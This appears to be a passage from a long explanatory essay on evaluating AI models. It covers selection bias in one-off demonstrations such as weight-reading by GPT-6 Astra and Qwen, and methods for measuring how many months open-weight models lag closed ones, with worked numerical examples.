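Castillo acknowledges his study's weaknesses. The margins of error on the boosts average about ±0.6 points, so the study could easily have missed a small boost. He used a single judge and didn't check whether it would give the same drawing the same score twice. The judge also belongs to the same family as one of the competitors, though a bias toward one lab's style would raise the scores of all that lab's drawings and leave the boosts unchanged. The test can't distinguish a lab that trains on SVG drawing in general from a lab with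 a good model, and he notes that Google openly does such training. The regression also measures each lab against the average, so if all seven had trained equally on the prompt, the boost would only make the combination look easier. The 42nd place out of 48 is some evidence against that.

The study is reassuring about cheating, but it doesn't make a single pelican drawing a better measure of a model. Castillo thought GLM-5.2's first pelican on a bicycle looked slightly better than the rest of its drawings, but the regression showed that the effect could be due to chance. Someone who had run the prompt only once might well have posted that picture as a sign of unusual talent.

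### Reading a network's weights

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, published by Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues on 2 November 2026, claims that frontier models, GPT-6 Astra in particular, can read and edit the weights of other neural networks. In one experiment, the researchers trained four small networks to play simplified versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway on a 10-by-10 grid. They then gave Astra each network's weights as text and asked which game it played. Astra had to answer in one response, without tools. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that Astra recognised what the networks were for.

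The next day, in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) reported that his 17 GB copy of Qwen could do this as well. These are the runs he describes:

| Game | Qwen's answer | Time | Confidence Qwen gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | Correct | 46 minutes | 72% |
| Pong | Correct | 65 minutes | 75% |
| Breakout | Correct | 52 minutes | 88% |
| Freeway | Still running when he wrote | | |

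Three games had one reported attempt each, and all three attempts succeeded. By the earlier table, that is compatible with a success rate as low as 37% on problems like these. If the unfinished Freeway run later ended in a wrong answer, the lower bound for three successes in four would be about 25%. Leaving that run out could make the success rate look too high, because long runs are more likely to fail and Willison was less hopeful about Freeway because the game is less famous.

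Qwen could have been guessing, since Breakout and Pong are obvious answers to a question about simple games on a grid, but it is much more likely that it got something from the weights. Willison checked that the four prompts were identical apart from the weights, so the wording couldn't have told Qwen which game was which. A model that always gave the same answer would have been right at most once, and one that picked at random from the four games would have got all three right 1 time in 64. A tester could check this further by giving Qwen the weights of an untrained network, to see whether it confidently names a game anyway.

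The post's comparison is narrower than the headline might suggest. Willison compared Qwen's answers with the published claims about Astra, and also ran the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro on Breakout, which Kimi got right in under ten minutes. The result shows that Qwen can sometimes do something that had looked like a frontier ability the day before, but not that it does so as often as Astra. Willison also repeats in the post that Qwen "somehow feels close to the leading proprietary models of 2025", but Qwen's three successes can't support that without results from those models on the same prompts.

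### The objections to the original claim

The part of *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that got the most attention was a repair to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small open-weight model that tends to repeat its reasoning until it runs out of tokens. According to *Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей* (2026), 93% of its answers on the MATH-500 mathematics test hit the limit of 32,768 tokens. Astra traced the problem to two of the model's layers and changed 131,072 parameters, or 0.016% of the total. The share of answers that hit the limit fell to 33%, and the score rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

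Astra could use Python for this job and test its ideas on practice problems. The successful session lasted about 20 hours, according to Инк. The programmer Matthew Honnibal called the paper misleading because it conflated what a model can tell from raw numbers alone with what it can do to another model once it can write and run code. Sean Goedecke went through the repair and argued that Astra had taken the same steps a human machine-learning researcher would.

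Both objections are about which ability the repair demonstrates, not whether it worked, and on that point they seem right. Finding a fault by running experiments for 20 hours is impressive, but it isn't much like looking at a page of numbers and seeing what they do. Willison made the same distinction and tested only the question without tools, so his runs are no evidence that a laptop model could carry out the repair.

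In Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford who wasn't involved, thinks the ability probably emerged only because Astra had trained on earlier experiments in which people did the same thing. If he's right, Astra still has the ability, but it may do much worse on a kind of network that nobody has written about.

Takehi and colleagues also tried to improve another small model's mathematics, that of Gemma 3 270M, but got no significant gain. Gemma rarely got stuck in loops, and its mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single cause that a small edit could remove. Reporting this failure makes the success more informative, because it suggests that Astra fixed a fault and didn't add mathematical ability.

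The researchers also published a great deal of evidence. Root.cz's *AI už dokáže upravovat neuronové sítě bez jejich přetrénování* lists the instructions, Astra's answers, the code it ran, the test results and the edited networks for every experiment they presented. With logs like these, other people can check that each success was real, but only the researchers can say how many other experiments they tried and didn't present.

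### A bet with the attempts fixed in advance

Evaluators can deal with selection by fixing the prompts and the number of attempts before anyone sees a result. The blogger Scott Alexander did this in June 2022, when he bet a reader called Vitor $100 about image models. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could draw most objects but often mixed up which object had which property. Alexander thought models would stop making this mistake as they grew, and Vitor disagreed.

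They settled on five prompts, one of which asked for a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. A model would make ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, a model got every detail right in at least one of the ten pictures for three of the five prompts. If they couldn't agree on the result, the writer Gwern Branwen would decide.

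Taking the best of ten is still selection, but here everyone knows about it and can calculate its effect. If a model got 10% of its pictures right, whatever the prompt, it would get at least one right in ten attempts at a prompt 65% of the time, and Alexander would win the bet 77% of the time. If it got one picture in 15 right, he would have an even chance of winning. The bet therefore tested whether models could draw such scenes at least sometimes, and winning it wouldn't show that they did so reliably.

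People still argued about the result, even though the terms were fixed. Three months later Alexander announced that he had already won, with pictures from Google's Imagen. Google didn't allow Imagen to draw people, so his prompts had robots instead. Readers complained that some details were wrong, and professional labellers at the data company Surge AI reviewed the pictures and agreed with them. Alexander agreed to wait until the end of the bet. In July 2025 he announced that he had won after all, with pictures from GPT-4o, and Gwern agreed.

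By then the five prompts had been public for three years, so a model might have trained on discussions of them. Even so, the bet is better evidence than a collection of striking pictures, since Alexander couldn't choose new scenes that suited the latest model. The written terms also made it obvious when he had changed the prompts.

### The case for demonstrations

Demonstrations are still worth posting, and they take almost no effort. Takehi and colleagues put their prompts online, and Willison could send one to a model with a single command. A careful test of whether laptop models can read network weights would have needed a set of networks, a scoring rule and weeks of work, and nobody had a reason to build one before seeing a laptop model do it.

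A demonstration is also easy to inspect. Anyone can see that a pelican's feet miss the pedals, or read Qwen's reasoning about Pac-Man, whereas an outsider can't inspect a model's work from a benchmark score of 48% alone. Willison published his prompts and Qwen's full answers, so readers can tell that he made one attempt per game and can try to repeat it.

Most importantly, a demonstration can reveal an ability that no benchmark tests. A benchmark can only measure what its makers thought of, and one good example is enough to show that they missed something. A demonstration can also reveal a fault, since a single wrongly filed contract proves that a model doesn't file documents correctly every time.

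The weight-reading demonstration could be turned into a comparison fairly easily, at least for question (b), about the weights. Someone would train perhaps 20 new networks on several games, so that neither model could rely on published answers, and give Qwen and GPT-5 the same prompts with a generous limit on reasoning. At the speed of Willison's laptop, one run of Qwen on each network would take about 18 hours. The GPT-5 runs would be much quicker, but they would have to be done before OpenAI retires the model on 11 December.

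## From comparisons to claims about capability trends

Suppose a careful test finds that Qwen 3.8 27B does as well as GPT-5 on 150 office tasks. Someone will probably turn the result into a headline such as "open models are a year behind" or "AI progress is fast". Getting from the test to the headline takes several premises:

1. The measured result is real, and not an accident of the runs or the tasks drawn.
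2. The tasks represent the ability that the headline names.
3. The older model was the best closed model of its date.
4. The dates are right.
5. There are enough dated results to calculate a rate.

The test can support only the first two, but the claim about being a year behind requires the first four, and the claim about fast progress requires all five.

### Joining many tests on one scale

Checking these premises takes scores for many models released over several years, and models of different dates have often taken different tests. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with this. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

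expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model should score 50% on a benchmark when the model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, both have a difficulty of about 145, but ARC-AGI's slope is 0.21 and WeirdML's is 0.08. A model with a capability of 150 should therefore score about 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML.

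Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores. If one model had scored 72% on ARC-AGI and another 59% on WeirdML, the formula would put both at 150, even though they had no test in common. In practice, a model needs results on at least four benchmarks. Shifting or stretching the whole scale doesn't change how well the formula fits, so Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

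Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes a similar measure, the Progress Index, which applies item response theory to the company's own tests. Raschka used it to measure lag because the tests in the better-known Intelligence Index change between versions.

Both indexes reduce a model to one number. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind ECI, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that this can't fully describe what a model can do. They chose it for simplicity and found that it predicts most scores fairly well. But Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on a test with images, while Gemini models did the reverse. Judging the two companies' progress by coding alone would therefore overrate Anthropic relative to Google.

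### Checking the premises against real scores

These are some of the scores that Epoch AI published with its estimate of the lag in May 2026:

| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 June 2025 | 146.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 144.7 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 |
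| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 159.4 |

The best closed score rose by 9.4 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, or about 1.1 points a month. At that rate, a one-point error in a model's score shifts the date matched to that score by almost a month. The uncertainty interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. Some of this uncertainty affects all the models together and matters less when comparing two of them, but a small lead on an index is still weak evidence of how many months ahead a model is.

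The choice of older model can matter just as much. If an open-weight model from August 2026 matches Claude Opus 4.1, a tester might report a lag of twelve months. But o3 had already passed Opus 4.1's level on this index in April 2025, so the lag would be at least sixteen months. Opus 4.1 may have been the right choice for other work, since the experts who graded GDPval preferred its files to GPT-5's. When people disagreed about which closed model was best, Cloutier and colleagues tested both, which is a sensible rule.

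An estimate of the open-weight lag also has to use the first open-weight model to reach the level. Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5's score on 20 April 2026, 256 days after GPT-5 came out, while Qwen 3.8 27B arrived after 372 days. Even if Willison was right about Qwen, his remark would apply to the lag of models that fit on a laptop, and the lag of open-weight models in general would be shorter.

A model can have more than one relevant date. OpenAI announced o3 and some of its results on 20 December 2024 and released it 117 days later. For claims about what people could use, the release date is the right one, but the announcement date is closer to when OpenAI had the ability. The maker of an open-weight model may also offer it as a service before publishing the weights. As Raschka notes, closed labs may reach a score with private models well before they release anything, in which case open-weight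 models are further behind the best models that exist than behind the best ones on sale.

### How evaluators measure lag

The lag at a given level of performance is the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach it. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's open-weight R1 reached the same level on several benchmarks on 20 January 2025, a lag of 130 days.

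That lag can be reported for either date. For January 2025, it means that closed models had reached the new open-weight model's level 130 days earlier. For September 2024, it means that open-weight models would take 130 days to match o1-preview. People often want the forward-looking figure, to know when they'll be able to download a model as good as today's best closed one, but nobody can measure it until an open-weight model reaches that level.

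Averaging only the completed cases underestimates the lag. If a closed model first reached some level within the past six months and an open-weight model has already matched it, the lag must be under six months. Longer lags haven't ended yet, so the average leaves them out. Backward-looking lag avoids this bias because every case is complete on the day the open-weight model comes out.

Tests of hacking ability in 2026 show that an open-weight model can be only months behind the frontier and still be significantly less capable. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the open-weight GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind on cyberattack tasks. CAISI, a US government body that also tests models, judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. Both findings can be right because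 in April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen. GLM-5.2 had roughly caught up with the closed models that came before those jumps. AISI says its result doesn't predict whether later open-weight models will make similar jumps.

Evaluators also choose the level in different ways. An analysis by WeirdML's developers uses fixed thresholds on 17 benchmarks, usually every five percentage points, and measures how long open-weight models took to cross each one after a closed model had. Raschka starts from the open-weight model's own score and looks back to the first closed model that matched or exceeded it. The two methods can give very different results because scores rise in jumps. In the table above, open-weight models took 256 days to reach a threshold of 150. But Gemini 3 Pro, the first closed model to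 match Kimi K2.6's score of 151.6, came out only 153 days before Kimi. The first figure is how long people waited for an open-weight model as good as GPT-5, and the second is how long closed models had been at Kimi's level.

Luck affects who crosses first. In an invented example, five closed models and one open-weight model all have a true score of 47% on some test, and chance moves each measured score by a standard deviation of 3 points. Each model then has a 16% chance of scoring 50% or more. The chance that at least one of the five closed models does so is

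1 − 0.84⁵ ≈ 0.58,

so the test will often show that closed models have crossed the 50% threshold and open-weight models haven't, although all six are equally good. Most benchmarks include more closed models than open-weight ones, so this bias tends to make the lag look longer.

The measured lag at a threshold will also be too long if nobody tested the open-weight model that would have crossed it first. The developers of WeirdML excluded crossings where an untested model would probably have changed the date. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these decisions, and the developers overruled some by hand, always to restore a data point. They published the reasons for each decision, which is the best protection available when a method needs this much judgement.

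### Estimates of the current lag

By October 2026 there was also an estimate for hacking from Epoch AI. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of cyber benchmarks, where closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. These are the main figures from 2026:

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
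| Epoch AI, May | ECI, averaged over every day from January to May | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| Developers of WeirdML | 9 public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Developers of WeirdML | 8 private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| AISI, July | Hacking tasks | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October | Cyber benchmarks | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December | Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days a month later |

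The figures disagree less than they seem to, because they were calculated under different rules. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date when the best closed model wasn't significantly better. It resampled the benchmark results many times, and the open-weight model counted as matching the closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. This rule is generous to open-weight models. Requiring them to have the higher score raises the estimated lag from four months to six.

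The same analysis found an average gap of 8 points, roughly equal to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. An 8-point gap is more consistent with six months than with four.

Raschka gets a much lower number for Kimi K3.1 Pro partly because he measures the lag on the day the weights came out, when it is at its lowest. Kimi's score matched that of Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old at the time. By 3 December, 29 days later, no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Suppose a new open-weight model came out every four months and was always two months behind at release (invented figures). The lag would climb from two months to six before each new release and average four, so someone who reports a two-month lag could be describing the same models as someone who reports four.

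The answer also depends on which open-weight models count. The best US model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December. Anyone who can't use Chinese models faces a lag nearly three months longer than the one in the headline.

Open-weight models lagged by six to seven months in hacking in October and by four months in general ability in May, so the two figures don't show that these models have fallen further behind. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* also warns that scores for a single domain can't be used to assess long-term trends, because they come from a different calculation.

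### Public and private benchmarks

The largest difference in the table is between public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can read, and private ones. The usual explanation is that makers of open-weight models train more heavily for public tests. Epoch AI thinks this is plausible and lists it as a reason its own estimate may be too low. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* uses the term "benchmaxxing" for an extreme form of this, in which a developer prioritizes high scores while the model lags at the abilities those scores are supposed to measure.

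There are other possible causes, though, and some of them would make the private figure too high:

- People who run private tests often avoid sending the questions to a Chinese developer's own service, and use another host that promises not to keep the data. A badly configured host can lower an open-weight model's score.
- OpenAI had access to many of the FrontierMath problems, and ARC Prize had to send its semi-private questions to closed models' makers in order to test them. If this helped closed models, they crossed thresholds earlier than they should have.
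- The private tests measure different things. All the benchmarks that the WeirdML developers classed as reasoning are private, so the longer lag could come from the kind of task.

Developers also reported many of the scores on the older public tests themselves, using varying settings. Still, training for public tests probably explains a good part of the difference, since there are independent reasons to expect it and none of the other causes looks large enough to double the lag. Confirming this would require two sets of questions of the same kind, written by the same people, with one published and the other kept private.

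### Whether the lag is longer in practical work

WeirdML's developers suspect that open-weight models are even further behind on real jobs than on private benchmarks. Model developers train on the kinds of task found in benchmarks, including private ones, because those tasks are easy to check automatically. The large closed labs probably have more varied data and more business customers reporting problems. WeirdML's developers describe this as speculation, and their data can't test it.

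Some measurements are consistent with this. On AISI's 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months old. Practical work often involves long chains of steps too. But AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them, and it warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities. Epoch's furniture test also showed a lag of about seven months.

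The best evidence on the other side comes from office work, where Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 10 points behind the leader on GDPval-AA. But that test's tasks are public, so it may have the same weakness as other public benchmarks. Some measured lags may also be too long. AISI says its set-up probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to find the prompts and tools that suit them. A company that depends on one of these models would make that effort.

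The lag between open-weight and closed models matters little for some jobs. Once an open-weight model can file scanned PDFs well enough, someone who needs that done gains little from a closed model that is months ahead. The same may be true for an experienced programmer who wants to check every change. The lag matters most to people whose work is still slightly too hard for the best models.

None of these estimates comes from a random sample of people's ordinary work. The lag is probably longer on long, complicated jobs, but any figure in months for practical work in general is a guess.

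### Dating a model on one's own tasks

People can measure the lag on their own work by running several closed models with known release dates and seeing where the open-weight model falls among them.

1. Choose closed models released at roughly equal intervals, each as close as possible to the best of its date.
2. Run all of them and the open-weight model on the same tasks, with the same rules for prompts, tools and scoring.
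3. Put the closed scores in date order. If a later model scores lower than an earlier one, use the earlier score for both dates, because closed models had already reached that level.
4. Find the date at which the closed models would have reached the open-weight model's score.

In an invented case, the closed models came out in months 0, 6, 12 and 18, and they score 30, 42, 55 and 70. An open-weight model released in month 24 scores 50, with a 95% margin of ±6. Its score lies between those of months 6 and 12. If closed models improved steadily in that period, they reached 50 in month

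6 + 6 × (50 − 42)/(55 − 42) ≈ 9.7,

so the open-weight model is about 14 months behind. At the ends of its margin, a score of 56 corresponds to month 12.4 and a score of 44 to month 6.9, which gives a lag of roughly 12 to 17 months.

That range doesn't include the error in the closed models' scores. If those scores also have margins of ±6 and all the errors are independent, the range widens to about 11 to 18 months. Using the same tasks for every model should narrow it somewhat.

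Nobody actually released a closed model in month 9.7, and other rules give quite different answers from the same scores:

| Rule | Lag |
|---|---|
| Count back to the last date when the best closed model wasn't significantly better | 6 months |
| Count back to the first closed model that scored at least 50 | 12 months |
| Interpolate between the closed models | 14 months |
| Time how long open-weight models took to reach the month-6 model's score of 42 | 18 months |

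The first rule gives six months because the month-12 model's lead of 55 to 50 is within the margin of error, and that model was the best until month 18. The last rule assumes that no earlier open-weight model had reached 42. Interpolation is a reasonable choice for a private test with only a few closed models because the result depends less on which months had a release. The tester has to state the chosen rule next to the number.

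A missing closed model can shift the date. If some other company had released a model in month 8 that would have scored 55, closed models would have reached 50 at about month 7.2, and the true lag would be 17 months. Ceiling effects can also make the date almost impossible to estimate. If the four closed models had scored 88, 92, 94 and 95, a margin of ±6 would cover almost the whole period. If the open-weight model scored below all the closed ones, the tester could only give a minimum lag. A score of 25, for example, would put it more than 24 months behind.

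Dating Qwen 3.8 27B this way will become harder on 11 December 2026, when OpenAI retires o3 and GPT-5. Until then, a tester can still run the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. These models cover the right period, though not all of them were the best of their date. The retirements will leave a one-year gap between GPT-4o and Opus 4.5, which includes the date in Willison's remark. Those two models are about 20 points apart on ECI, so a model that scores between them could belong almost anywhere in that year.

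### Why two models don't give a rate

You can't work out how fast closed or open-weight models are improving from one score for each. If an older closed model scores 50 and an open-weight model released a year later scores 60 (invented figures), the difference is 10 points a year, but neither kind of model necessarily improved at that rate. The best closed model may have gone from 50 to 62 in that year, or from 50 to 90. The two scores also don't show whether open-weight models are catching up, because that requires knowing how far behind they were a year earlier.

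The best-fitting straight line through the scores of the four closed models in the dating example rises by about 27 points a year. With a margin of ±6 on each score, the margin on that rate is about ±5 points a year if the errors are independent. With only two of those models, released a year apart, the margin would be about ±8.5, and there would be no way to see whether the improvement had been steady. Even with four, the apparent acceleration in the gains, from 12 to 13 to 15 points, could easily be chance. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and estimated that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Even with that much data, the 95% interval ran from 0.45 to 0.67.

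A trend in the lag is harder to measure than the lag itself, and people who have tried disagree. WeirdML's developers found that the lag was shortest around January 2025 and has grown since. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, shows it shrinking from almost ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months. AISI also found that the lag in hacking, which was six to ten months through most of 2025, has since shrunk.

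The tests differ, but some of the disagreement comes from the starting point. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, 9.8 months behind on the Intelligence Index, and R1 less than four weeks later, about four months behind on other tests. The lag will tend to shrink in a trend that starts from V3, and is much more likely to grow than shrink in one that starts from R1.

How fast progress looks also depends on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares two popular charts of AI progress. ECI has risen in a roughly straight line, while METR's estimates of the length of task that models can complete have curved sharply upwards. If task length were the true measure of capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress before it. The essay argues that no current measure has units of equal size, so neither chart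 shows the real shape of progress.

Lag in months mostly avoids this problem, because stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change which model reached a level first, or when. Even the interpolated date in the invented case stays at month 9.7 if the tester uses the logarithm of the odds of success instead of the percentage. But a lag only compares open-weight models with closed ones. If closed models stopped improving tomorrow, the lag would keep growing until an open-weight model caught up. If both kinds improved twice as fast, the lag could stay the same.
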